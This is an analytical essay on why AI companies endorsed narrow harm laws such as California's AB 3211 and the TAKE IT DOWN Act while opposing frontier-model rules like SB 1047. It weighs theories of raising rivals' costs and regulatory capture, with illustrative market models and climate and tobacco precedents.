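# Why AI companies back narrow harm laws and resist frontier-model rules: what theories of corporate political strategy predict

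## The pattern to be explained

Since 2024 several AI and technology companies have endorsed laws against specific harms from artificial intelligence while opposing, or trying to weaken, rules on how developers build the most capable models. On 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to California State Senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, his bill on safety precautions for the largest AI models. Five days later Tong (2024) reported in the Reuters article *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* that the company supported AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote the letters on both bills.

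AB 3211 is an example of a narrow harm law, which targets one identified injury or use of AI. SB 1047 is a frontier rule that would have put safety, disclosure, audit and liability duties on developers of the most capable models. Why companies back the first kind of law and resist the second is a question about corporate political strategy, which is anything a firm does to influence public policy, including lobbying, testimony, donations, coalitions, public endorsements and legislative drafting. Researchers who study business and politics have proposed several conflicting answers.

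### Four measures

A law can be narrow in subject and still costly to comply with, as the California bill AB 3211 shows. The final version of the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), dated 23 August, applied to anyone who offered Californians a generative AI system, paid or free, that could produce realistic fake images, video or audio. It covered these providers regardless of their revenue, computing power or training costs. The bill required them to attach provenance data (a machine-readable record of where content came from, such as a watermark) that was difficult to remove, and to give the public a tool for reading it. They also had to test whether their methods held up and whether their systems could put false provenance data on other content, then send full reports to the state's Department of Technology within 90 days. Online platforms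 with at least two million monthly users in California had to label the content they distributed, and makers of recording devices had to let owners mark genuine recordings. The department could fine violators up to $100,000 for each intentional or grossly negligent violation and $25,000 for each other violation. The state Senate shelved the bill on 31 August without a floor vote.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set size thresholds. The version both chambers passed defined a "covered model" as one whose training both used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) produced a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10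 million. From 2027 a state agency would reset the computing thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down fully, and publish a written safety protocol, redacted where necessary. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's examples included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year, and they had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

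The Attorney General could sue for damages and injunctions. Developers could face civil penalties for a safety violation only if it had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later ones, so a developer just over the threshold risked about $10 million and then $30 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

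The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without their consent, whether the images are real photographs or AI-made forgeries. Websites and apps that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

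Senators introduced the NO FAKES Act in July 2024 and again in April 2025. The bill would give every person a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. People who distribute unauthorised replicas would be liable, as would companies whose products exist mainly to make them. Online services could avoid liability by removing replicas when notified. The person imitated, or whoever holds the rights, would enforce this right by suing.

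Of the four, only SB 1047 put duties on a developer before training began. The two federal measures apply mostly to people who publish harmful material and platforms that host it. A company that builds a general-purpose model but runs no such platform would have few duties under either.

### What the companies said

News summaries tend to blur the differences between the positions a firm can take on a bill. A firm that endorses a bill supports it without conditions. A firm that declares itself neutral takes no side, though it may still send comments. "Support if amended" means that the firm does not yet support the bill but would if specific changes were made. "Oppose unless amended" also asks for specific changes, but the firm opposes the bill until they are made. A firm that opposes a bill outright asks legislators to vote no.

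Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved along this scale during the summer. Its conditional letter on SB 1047 was dated 23 July (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Its largest request was that the state give up "broad pre-harm enforcement" and instead require developers to write safety plans (The Nation, 2024). KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that Wiener partly accepted this, removing the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter of opposition, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the new text was "halfway" between its own version and the original, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. This was more favorable than neutrality but not an endorsement, so accounts that list Anthropic as a supporter of SB 1047 overstate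 its position.

Google and Meta objected to the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes a committee analysis that listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". Meta's objections were stronger than that word suggests. Local News Matters reported that the company told lawmakers the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and a Meta representative told the Los Angeles Times that the bill was "really hard" to fix by editing.

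Microsoft's stance on the bill was less clear. It told KQED that it had taken no position and would prefer federal legislation, and one of its lobbyists told The Nation that it was "officially neutral." But LAist counted Microsoft among the companies that sent lawmakers lengthy letters about the bill. Microsoft was clearer about AB 3211. *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill* (Jackson, 2024) reported letters of support from all three companies.

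At the federal level, Google and Meta publicly backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. OpenAI endorsed the NO FAKES Act in 2024, and Google's YouTube endorsed it in 2025.

| Company | AB 3211 | SB 1047 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Endorsed | Opposed | No position found | Endorsed |
| Anthropic | No position found | Support if amended (July); benefits "likely outweigh" costs, no endorsement (August) | No position found | No position found |
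| Google | No position found | Opposed unless amended | Endorsed | Endorsed, through YouTube |
| Meta | No position found | Registered "concerns"; argued against the bill | Endorsed | No position found |
| Microsoft | Endorsed | Neutral; preferred federal law | No position found | No position found |

No company in the table opposed any of the three narrow laws, and none endorsed SB 1047. This pattern rests on fewer observations than the size of the table suggests, because nine of the twenty cells record no position. Only OpenAI, Google and Meta both backed a narrow law and opposed SB 1047. Microsoft did one of the two, and Anthropic does not really fit.

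### Interest, preference and position

A company's letters may not show what it wants, so its interest, preference and position need to be distinguished. A firm's interest is whatever raises its profit. Its preference is how it ranks the possible laws, including no law at all. Its position is what it says in public. Interest usually shapes preference, though managers can misjudge what is profitable, and some of them care about safety for its own sake. The link between preference and position is looser, because a firm chooses its public statements based partly on what it expects legislators to do.

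Suppose a firm would lose nothing without a law, $10 million a year under a modest law and $100 million under a strict one, so it prefers no law. Suppose also that passing the modest law would end the push for the strict one. If the firm sees a 5 percent chance of the strict law passing should the modest one fail, blocking the modest law costs it $5 million a year on average. That is less than $10 million, so the firm opposes the modest law. At a 20 percent chance, the expected cost of blocking is $20 million a year, and the firm does better to endorse the modest law. The two choices cost the same at 10 percent. The firm's interest and its ranking of the outcomes are the same throughout, and only the regulatory threat changes, meaning the likelihood and cost, as the firm sees them, of a stricter law passing if it does nothing.

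A second firm would gain from the modest law, perhaps because its products already comply and its competitors' do not, so it endorses the law at both 5 and 20 percent. At 20 percent, both firms send the legislature much the same letter, and a reader cannot infer their different motives from it. The first firm is giving strategic support, meaning that it backs a law it ranks below its preferred outcome because that outcome looks unattainable. The second is giving sincere support, since it would want the law even without political pressure.

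Opposition is also hard to interpret. A firm may denounce a bill it could accept in order to win amendments, or stay quiet about one it likes because its allies hate it. In its letter on SB 1047, OpenAI said it preferred federal to state regulation of frontier models, and it granted that states could write targeted rules on matters such as deepfakes. This doesn't show whether OpenAI would have preferred SB 1047 to several more years with no frontier law of any kind, because a company that expects a federal law, or says it does, is comparing the state bill with that law.

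Press reports of the endorsements from OpenAI and Microsoft date from after AB 3211 was softened. The spring committee analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) describes fines of up to $1 million or 5 percent of a violator's global revenue (whichever was greater), yearly risk reports checked by independent auditors, and a duty to report vulnerabilities within 24 hours. It lists no AI company among the registered supporters or opponents. By late August the Assembly had passed the bill 62 to 0, the audits and the 24-hour duty had been removed, and the maximum fine was $100,000 per violation. The companies may have wanted a labelling law all along, or they may equally have accepted a softened one that looked likely to pass. To tell which, one would need to know what the law would have cost them, what they asked for in private, and whether their support would have outlasted the pressure.

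### Limits of the pattern

Trade associations broke the pattern by opposing both the narrow bill, AB 3211, and the frontier bill, SB 1047. On the day Reuters reported OpenAI's support for AB 3211, TechNet (2024), a technology industry group, wrote to Wicks to oppose it. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice also signed the letter. The Chamber also led a coalition that "strongly" opposed SB 1047 (California Chamber of Commerce, *Floor Alert*, 2024).

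The TechNet letter suggests one reason. Many of its objections concerned duties on platforms, which would have had to label everything their users posted, and on makers of cameras and recorders, and OpenAI was neither. An association speaks for members with different interests, so its letter may overstate some members' objections. It can also take positions that a member would rather not take under its own name. Google and Meta both belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, so the empty AB 3211 cells in their rows could reflect opposition, indifference or internal disagreement.

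Resistance to frontier rules also varied among companies and over time. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, endorsed SB 1047 in the last week the legislature considered it. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's next frontier bill, while the main trade groups opposed it unless amended, according to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis. By 2026, other companies had begun to back parts of frontier regulation. An explanation must therefore account for more than the summer of 2024.

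### Five explanations

Five explanations compete, and more than one could be true of the same company.

- **Raising rivals' costs:** a firm supports measures that cost its competitors more than they cost the firm itself, and fights those that would leave it at a disadvantage.
- **Regulatory capture:** the industry, by its own action, consistently directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, so that the laws it endorses are the ones it has managed to shape.
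- **Preemptive accommodation:** companies concede a modest measure so that people who want a stricter one stop pressing or lose support (federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, is a different thing despite the name).
- **Proactive and reactive strategy:** some firms engage early, while the content of a law is still open, and others respond only once a law looks likely, so a company's position depends partly on when it entered the debate.
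- **Sincere agreement:** the companies think the narrow laws are good policy and the frontier bills they opposed were bad policy, and their letters mean what they say.

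## Compliance costs that fall harder on rivals

The simplest explanation for the pattern is that firms back laws that cost them little and oppose laws that cost them a lot. SB 1047's audits, assessments and penalties could have been expensive for a large developer, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires almost nothing of one that runs no platform. That difference is enough to explain why a company would dislike SB 1047 more, without any theory of strategy.

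This direct-cost account explains opposition better than support, though. If a law costs a firm nothing, the firm can stay silent. A letter of endorsement takes some effort and can irritate allies in the same trade association, so a firm that writes one presumably expects something in return. The account also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI and Microsoft endorsed AB 3211, which would have given them real work to do.

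One answer is that a company's position depends on how much a law would add to the cost of what the company already does. OpenAI had been attaching provenance metadata to images from its DALL-E 3 generator since early 2024, which would have met part of the bill's demands, though not all, because such metadata is easy to strip. Google and Meta, whose platforms fall under the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty, already employed people and used software to take down prohibited material. But outsiders can rarely see the added cost, and assuming it was low whenever a company endorsed a law makes this explanation impossible to refute.

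### Profiting from a cost that everyone pays

A firm can also profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its competitors more. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* traces the idea to a 1968 article by the economist Oliver Williamson, who was thinking of a legal case against a US mining firm. Williamson's example was a negotiated wage increase for key workers. A mine that relies on machines can bear higher wages more easily than one that relies on labour, so its owner might welcome an expensive settlement.

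*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gave the first formal model of the strategy and compared it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until a competitor closes and then raises its prices. The predator loses money for as long as the competitor holds out, which makes the threat hard to believe. But a competitor whose costs have gone up cuts its output and raises its prices, so the other firm can gain immediately. Salop and Scheffman (1987) later stressed that the strategy can be profitable even if the competitor stays in the market.

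A law can produce the same effect, with the state enforcing it. In *The Strategic Use of Regulatory Investment by Industry Sub-Groups*, Oster (1982) applied this reasoning to groups within an industry, some of which may want a regulation because it burdens the others. This matters for AI because any given bill affects companies in the industry quite differently. Some sell access to models they keep on their own servers. Others publish their models for anyone to download, run social platforms, or build products on models someone else trained.

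### An illustrative market

This invented example shows when a large firm gains from regulation and when it loses. Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the total quantity sold. Two large firms can make each unit for 10, and a small firm can for 25. Each firm chooses how much to produce while taking the others' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition.

The equilibrium price is (100 + 10 + 10 + 25) / 4, or 36.25. In this market each firm's output equals the price minus its unit cost, and its profit is the square of its output, so each large firm earns about 689 and the small firm about 127.

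Now suppose a law imposes a fixed compliance cost of 150 on every firm. The small firm would lose money, so it leaves. With two firms remaining, the price rises to 40 and each large firm earns 900 before compliance and 750 after it. That is about 61 more than the 689 it earned without the law, and the gain comes at customers' expense. If the law exempts the small firm, it stays, the price does not change, and each large firm earns 689 − 150 = 539.

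| Illustrative law | Price | Profit of each large firm | Profit of the small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 36.25 | 689 | 127 |
| Fixed cost of 150 for every firm | 40 | 750 | Leaves the market |
| Fixed cost of 150 for large firms only | 36.25 | 539 | 127 |
| Extra cost of 5 per unit for every firm | 40 | 625 | 100 |
| Extra cost per unit of 2 for large firms and 10 for the small one | 39.75 | 770 | 23 |

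In this market, the large firms benefit from a uniform fixed compliance cost only if it falls between about 127 and 211. Below that range, as with a cheap disclosure rule, the small firm can afford to stay, so the large firms pay for compliance and gain nothing. Above it, compliance costs the large firms more than they gain from the small firm's exit.

The type of cost also matters. All the firms lose if each pays an extra 5 per unit, but if the extra cost per unit is much higher for the small firm, as in the last row, the large firms gain even though the small one survives. Salop and Scheffman had this last case in mind, and it does not require firms to differ in size. A firm could be favoured because its technology happens to suit the rule.

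### Climate rules and adjustment costs

The best-developed evidence on how companies benefit when compliance costs fall harder on rivals comes from climate policy. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) argues that some companies lobbied for the American Clean Energy and Security Act because they had low adjustment costs and expected to take business from domestic competitors with high ones. The bill, which the US House of Representatives passed in June 2009, would have capped carbon emissions and let firms trade permits.

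Aluminium producers illustrate the contrast because smelting uses a lot of electricity. Alcoa, which supported the bill, had long-term hydroelectric contracts covering nearly 70 percent of its smelting. Its competitor Noranda had one smelter, in Missouri, and bought power from a utility that generated almost all its electricity from coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

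Kennard's model has two firms in Cournot competition. Regulation of strictness r adds r/F to a firm's cost per unit, where F measures how well prepared the firm is. Firm i's profit before political contributions is (α + rγ)² / 9, where α is the level of demand and γ = 1/Fⱼ − 2/Fᵢ. Profit rises with r only when γ is positive, which means that the competitor's cost per unit must go up by more than twice as much as the firm's own. A slight advantage is not enough. (The same factor of two applies to the large firms in the illustrative market, if their costs rise together.)

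To see whether investors expected such winners, Kennard looked at manufacturers' share prices after the House vote. Returns were negative on average, but positive for a minority of firms in many industries. She also estimated what the bill would cost each firm from its location, since some states depend much more on coal than others. Firms whose competitors faced high costs were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill. This is fairly direct evidence for the theory, because she measured the burden on competitors instead of inferring it from a company's size. It does not exclude other motives. Researchers she cites point to the free permits from some carbon-trading schemes, which firms can sell at a profit, and Alcoa belonged to the business coalition whose draft was the model for the bill.

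A firm may also discover only after a rule passes that it can comply more easily than its rivals. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable-energy standard that the state's voters approved in 2004. It then found that it could comply with little effort, while the older gas plants it competed with could not. In 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter standard. An AI developer could likewise oppose its first frontier rule, learn what compliance costs, and then support the next one.

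### What lobbying records show about size

Climate policy might be a special case. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) looked for the effect across the US economy. Their model distinguishes between fixed and per-unit costs, as the table above does, but includes many firms instead of three. It predicts that large firms will support rules that mainly add fixed costs, because the least profitable competitors then close, and that firms of every size will resist rules that add a cost to each unit sold.

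US lobbying disclosures rarely make it easy to tell which side a company was on. The word "support" in a report may refer to a resolution that would block a regulation, or it may just be part of a bill's title. For an earlier draft of *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) therefore read a sample of reports by hand and sorted them into support for stricter regulation, opposition to it, and position unknown. They trained a text classifier on most of the sample and tested it on the rest. They excluded companies that had lobbied on both sides of the same topic in the same year.

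The latest version covers more than 20,000 reports that mention specific regulatory costs. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Macedoni and Weinberger put the program's accuracy at 86 to 87 percent. They checked a separate sample by hand and found no sign that the errors were skewed in one direction. With capital held constant, a company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than one at the 25th. The link was stronger in concentrated industries and in those where compliance costs were mostly fixed.

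They tested three other reasons why large firms might support regulation, using a different measure for each:

- Large firms may lobby for rules in order to shape them, so the economists took account of lobbying expenditure.
- Established firms may use strict standards to advertise their quality, for which research spending served as a proxy.
- Support may be a way to improve a company's reputation, which they measured with ratings of environmental and social performance.

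Some of these factors were associated with greater support, but the relationship between size and support stayed about as strong after the economists accounted for them. This supports the theory, though the proxies are rough. For example, a company can shape a rule without spending much more on lobbying if legislators already want its advice.

More importantly for AI, none of the three tests accounts for the threat of harsher regulation. Large companies attract more attention from legislators, so they may have more reason to accept a modest rule before a harsher one arrives. That could produce the same correlation between size and support even if the companies had no interest in driving out competitors. Lobbying reports also don't show how a firm privately ranks the outcomes. The economists also found that more heavily regulated industries had more closures, with small firms accounting for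 all of the increase, but they say this does not prove that regulation caused small firms to leave.

The comparison also leaves out many of the firms the theory is about. The 2024 draft drew its financial data from Compustat, a database of listed companies. A small listed company has shareholders and lobbyists, and is not much like an AI start-up with twenty employees. Regulatory burden may also not rise or fall steadily with firm size. In a commentary on other research into listed companies, Fortune (2024) reported that the burden was greatest for mid-sized firms with the potential to grow, not for the smallest or largest.

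### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco act

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, is a well-known example of a market leader asking for regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited the company's support for federal tobacco rules as evidence that big business often wants more government. In 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". It put the making and marketing of tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Macedoni and Weinberger recount that Philip Morris was the law's loudest supporter, while its smaller competitors R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought it hardest.

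The act required testing and reporting from every cigarette company, and Philip Morris could spread the cost over far more sales. This explains why a company selling a discount brand might have feared for its survival. It does less to explain the opposition of R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, which was large and unlikely to close over compliance costs. The act's limits on advertising may better explain its opposition, because such limits hurt a company that already owns the leading brand less than one trying to win its customers. If so, the case is closer to Kennard's theory than to the story about small firms leaving the market.

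### Who pays under the narrow laws

Applied to AI, the theory starts with two facts about a bill, namely which companies pay and whether small ones are exempt.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, whatever their revenue or number of users. Email services and internet access providers are exempt, but a small forum must run a process for receiving complaints and meet the same 48-hour deadline as Facebook. Part of that cost is fixed, since every platform needs the process, and part grows with the number of complaints.

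This gives large platforms a possible competitive reason to support the act, and Google and Meta both did. But they would have that reason as platform owners, not as AI developers. A company that only develops models gains no advantage from the act, because it and its competitors in that business all pay little under it. The theory predicts that such a company will be indifferent, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no recorded position. This confirms the theory only weakly, because a missing position can have many explanations. It is also unclear whether the duty would push small platforms out of business. If it would not, the large ones just have an extra expense.

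The NO FAKES Act fits this explanation somewhat better. A start-up that specialises in cloning voices is much more exposed to the bill's liability rules than a company whose general-purpose model can imitate a voice among many other things. OpenAI and YouTube both endorsed the bill. YouTube already ran a large system for handling copyright complaints and could adapt it for less than a new video site would spend building one.

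Of the narrow laws, AB 3211 best fits the theory that companies back rules that raise their rivals' costs. It had no size threshold for AI providers, and much of the work, such as building a tool to read provenance data, would have cost a small company about as much as a large one. Compliance was also harder for developers who let people download their image models, because users could delete the code that added a watermark. OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe all had more staff for this work than a start-up did. They could therefore have gained from the bill, but they may have backed it for other reasons.

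### Frontier rules and size thresholds

Safety plans, audits and incident reporting involve large fixed costs. The theory therefore predicts that the biggest developers would favour a frontier rule with no threshold, despite its cost to them, if it were expensive enough to force out smaller competitors. A threshold reverses the prediction because only the large developers have to pay. The third row of the table shows this case, where each large firm earns 539 instead of 689.

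SB 1047 had thresholds of this kind, and none of the large developers endorsed it. That fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies dislike expensive laws. The two explanations differ only in what they predict about the threshold. The theory predicts that large developers would ask California to lower or remove it so that the law also burdened small developers. OpenAI instead argued that regulation of frontier models belonged at the federal level, an objection that a lower threshold would not have addressed.

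Lobbying since then does not suggest that companies see state rules as protection. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) describes an analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen of 2025 disclosures, which found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI, overwhelmingly for corporate interests that wanted to influence federal policy or block state rules. The total covers many companies and kinds of law, so it is weak evidence of any one developer's view of frontier rules.

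Critics of frontier-model rules, including investors in start-ups and supporters of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), argue that the rules protect incumbents. A company like Google can assign lawyers and safety researchers to a new law without much strain, while a start-up may have to take engineers off its product. Over time, the critics say, only companies that can afford to comply will build advanced models.

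The usual reply is that the threshold would have exempted small developers. A start-up that spent $20 million training its own model would have been well below SB 1047's $100 million line, so it would have had no obligations under the bill and might even have benefited. The Cato Institute similarly noted in an article on pollution control that small plants could benefit from environmental regulation if inspectors checked them less often and less carefully than large ones.

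This answer works well for small start-ups, but less well for a company that is growing quickly. The firms most likely to threaten OpenAI or Google can nearly match their spending and are about to cross the threshold. *Fortune*'s point about mid-sized companies would apply to these firms, if it holds for AI. But a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can probably pay an auditor. Compliance would have to be very expensive to stop it, particularly if its investors were willing to cover several years of losses. Potential liability or a long delay before release seems more likely to stop it than the cost of writing a safety plan.

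Open-weight developers face difficulties that come from publishing their models, not only from their size. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor use, add safeguards later and cut off a customer, but a company that has published its model cannot do this for the copies that other people run. SB 1047 applied its shutdown requirement only to models the developer still controlled, which removed one problem. But before release the developer still had to consider what others might do with the model, including after modifying it, since cheap fine-tuning did not produce a new covered model.

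The threshold therefore spared small developers of open-weight models, and people who adapted larger ones cheaply, while leaving Meta with a burden that its closed competitors did not share. Exempt start-ups could still have suffered indirectly. Many built on models they had downloaded for free, and if the law had led Meta to stop publishing its largest models, they would have had to pay for access or use something worse.

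This is a fairly clear test of the theory of raising rivals' costs, and it does not depend on small firms. If SB 1047 would have hurt Meta much more than developers of closed models, those developers had a reason to support it. But OpenAI opposed it outright, and Google opposed it unless amended. Perhaps the difference in costs was smaller than the factor of two in Kennard's model, or perhaps the two companies doubted that Meta's loss would bring them many customers. Foreign developers could also have kept publishing open-weight models that California would have struggled to regulate, which would have reduced the benefit of restraining Meta. Anthropic, which also develops closed models, came closest to doing what the theory predicts. It asked the state to rely on written safety plans, and it had published its own in 2023. But OpenAI and Google had published similar plans by summer 2024, so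 low adjustment costs do not easily explain why only Anthropic moved towards supporting the bill.

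## Regulatory capture

Compliance costs can explain whether a company supports or opposes a bill, but companies also influence what bills contain. Theories of regulatory capture concern that influence and whether an industry uses it at the public's expense.

### Stigler and Peltzman

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a good subject to supply and demand. Industries want it because the state can pay them subsidies or keep competitors out, and politicians supply it to groups that can reward them. He claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now associate it with him.

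Stigler's reasoning depends on who finds it worthwhile to organise. Suppose a rule costs ten million consumers $6 each and gives five firms $10 million each. The public loses $60 million and the firms gain $50 million, so the rule does more harm than good. But few people will spend an afternoon fighting over $6, while each firm could spend millions on lobbying and still profit. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the point that a small group of producers finds it easier to act together than a large, scattered group of consumers.

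This overstates industry's influence, since industries often lose. An admiring anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the article, starting with its overstated claims. The economist Sam Peltzman corrected the theory in 1976 with a model in which a politician gains support when the industry's profit rises and loses support when consumers pay more. The politician sets the regulated price to maximize overall support.

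Suppose one producer with a unit cost of 10 serves the whole market from the earlier example, where demand is P = 100 − Q. Its profit is (P − 10)(100 − P), which peaks at 2,025 when the price is 55. Near the peak, a small price cut barely reduces profit. Cutting the price from 55 to 50 lowers profit by 25 and leaves consumers 237.5 better off. A politician who cares at all about consumers' votes will therefore set the price below 55. If a dollar of profit brings the politician twice as much support as a dollar saved by consumers, the best price for the politician is 40. If it brings five times as much, the best price is 50. The degree of capture therefore varies, and it falls when voters pay attention.

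For AI, the strictness of a law can take the place of the price. Most voters understand what is wrong with a sexual deepfake, and a politician who sided with industry could lose votes. Far fewer follow arguments about how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. So politicians should concede the least to the industry on laws like the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the most on the technical details of frontier rules. The companies' endorsements are compatible with this, but it suggests they were accepting laws they could not stop more than obtaining laws they wanted.

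### What would prove capture

A law can also help an industry's biggest firms without being the result of regulatory capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later, less absolute view, in which rules that improve health or safety may still reduce competition. His examples include US drug approval, which large companies handle more easily than small innovators, and the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms, whose costs led many smaller banks to close.

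Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a standard of proof for claims of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, specifically enough for others to dispute it. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, that the industry intended this shift, and that it acted in a way that could have caused it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Carpenter's related warning that a rule may match a group's preferences without the group having captured it.

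SB 1047 shows how hard it is to prove regulatory capture. Anthropic asked California to remove most of the bill's provisions for enforcement before harm occurs, and Senator Wiener partly agreed. The request is on record and the bill changed as Anthropic wanted, so there is good evidence of influence. There is less agreement about whether the change hurt the public. A critic could say that a safety law has to work before a catastrophe, because nobody can undo one. Anthropic could reply that officials would have enforced standards that nobody yet knew how to write. Until that dispute is settled, the amendment can be called successful lobbying, but only possibly capture.

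AI providers presumably welcomed the softer text of AB 3211, but the text does not show who asked for the changes.

### Obtaining rules and preventing them

Stigler focused mostly on industries that obtain rules, such as licences that keep newcomers out. Carpenter uses "corrosive capture" for the reverse, in which firms weaken regulation or its enforcement. An industry can also prevent a rule from passing. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture to include all of these outcomes, and notes that most people who discuss capture in AI mean only the kind that keeps competitors out.

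In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on Stigler and Olson to argue that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench companies like Google and Facebook. He prefers general law, such as fraud and negligence. His argument applies to the deepfake statutes that AI companies back as well as the frontier-model rules they resist, so he would be suspicious of both. But it rests on theory and the history of earlier technologies, not on evidence that AI companies wrote any of the bills discussed here.

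Companies can use money to pursue either kind of capture, by making donations, paying lobbyists or hiring former officials. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who helped found the AI company Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements.

Influence through expertise is harder to see. A legislator whose staff cannot test a model has to rely on people who can, and many of them work for its developer. The company can withhold unfavourable information or persuade officials to ask one question rather than another. For instance, if a hearing on AI safety is about how customers misuse models, the developer's own choices may hardly come up. This influence requires no payment, and the company's experts may believe everything they say.

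### What researchers have found about AI

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They gave the experts a list of ways in which companies influence policy, asked them to add to it, and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Only four experts called donations and gifts important at the time.

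Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of those thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is some evidence against the theory of raising rivals' costs, though the group was small. The experts also reported that companies were pushing for rules on individual uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose models. They said this months before the companies' letters on SB 1047, so they were not just describing that fight in hindsight.

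Interviews like these can reveal private dealings that leave no public record, but they cannot show that a company changed a particular law. The figure of 15 out of 17 measures agreement among the experts, not the strength of the industry's influence. The sample was not random, and the list of mechanisms may have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

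In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the EU's negotiations over its AI Act. The paper reports 249 instances of these mechanisms, with none in 11 of the articles. The most common justification for industry positions, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

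The frequencies depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers had shared and 3 percent of those from Reuters. Coding was also difficult. Two people coded each article independently, then agreed on final labels together. Before discussion, they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

The definition is also broad. It includes exaggerating what a technology can do and disregarding existing law, although a company that infringes copyright may be breaking a rule without influencing one. The 249 instances are therefore not 249 captured policies, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what it causes. Coding news stories can show which tactics and arguments reporters describe, but it misses whatever stays out of the news, which probably includes a lot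 of lobbying.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies present the science of evaluating AI risks as rigorous enough to support self-governance but too young to support binding law. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that this science was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. In 2024 Anthropic told California that the immaturity of the science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yet both companies rely on evaluations in their voluntary safety policies, which promise stronger precautions once a model reaches certain capabilities. Yew and Judge also argue that research grants and partnerships with government institutes lend the companies' position authority.

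The two claims conflict less than they seem to. A company can revise its own policy in a month, whereas a legislature may take years to correct a bad test written into law. Anthropic also later said that the amended SB 1047 would probably do more good than harm, which is odd if it aimed to avoid all binding rules. Yew and Judge use selected examples to show how safety research could help a company resist regulation. They do not test how often this happens or whether it works, and they do not claim that safety techniques fail or that companies adopt them in bad faith.

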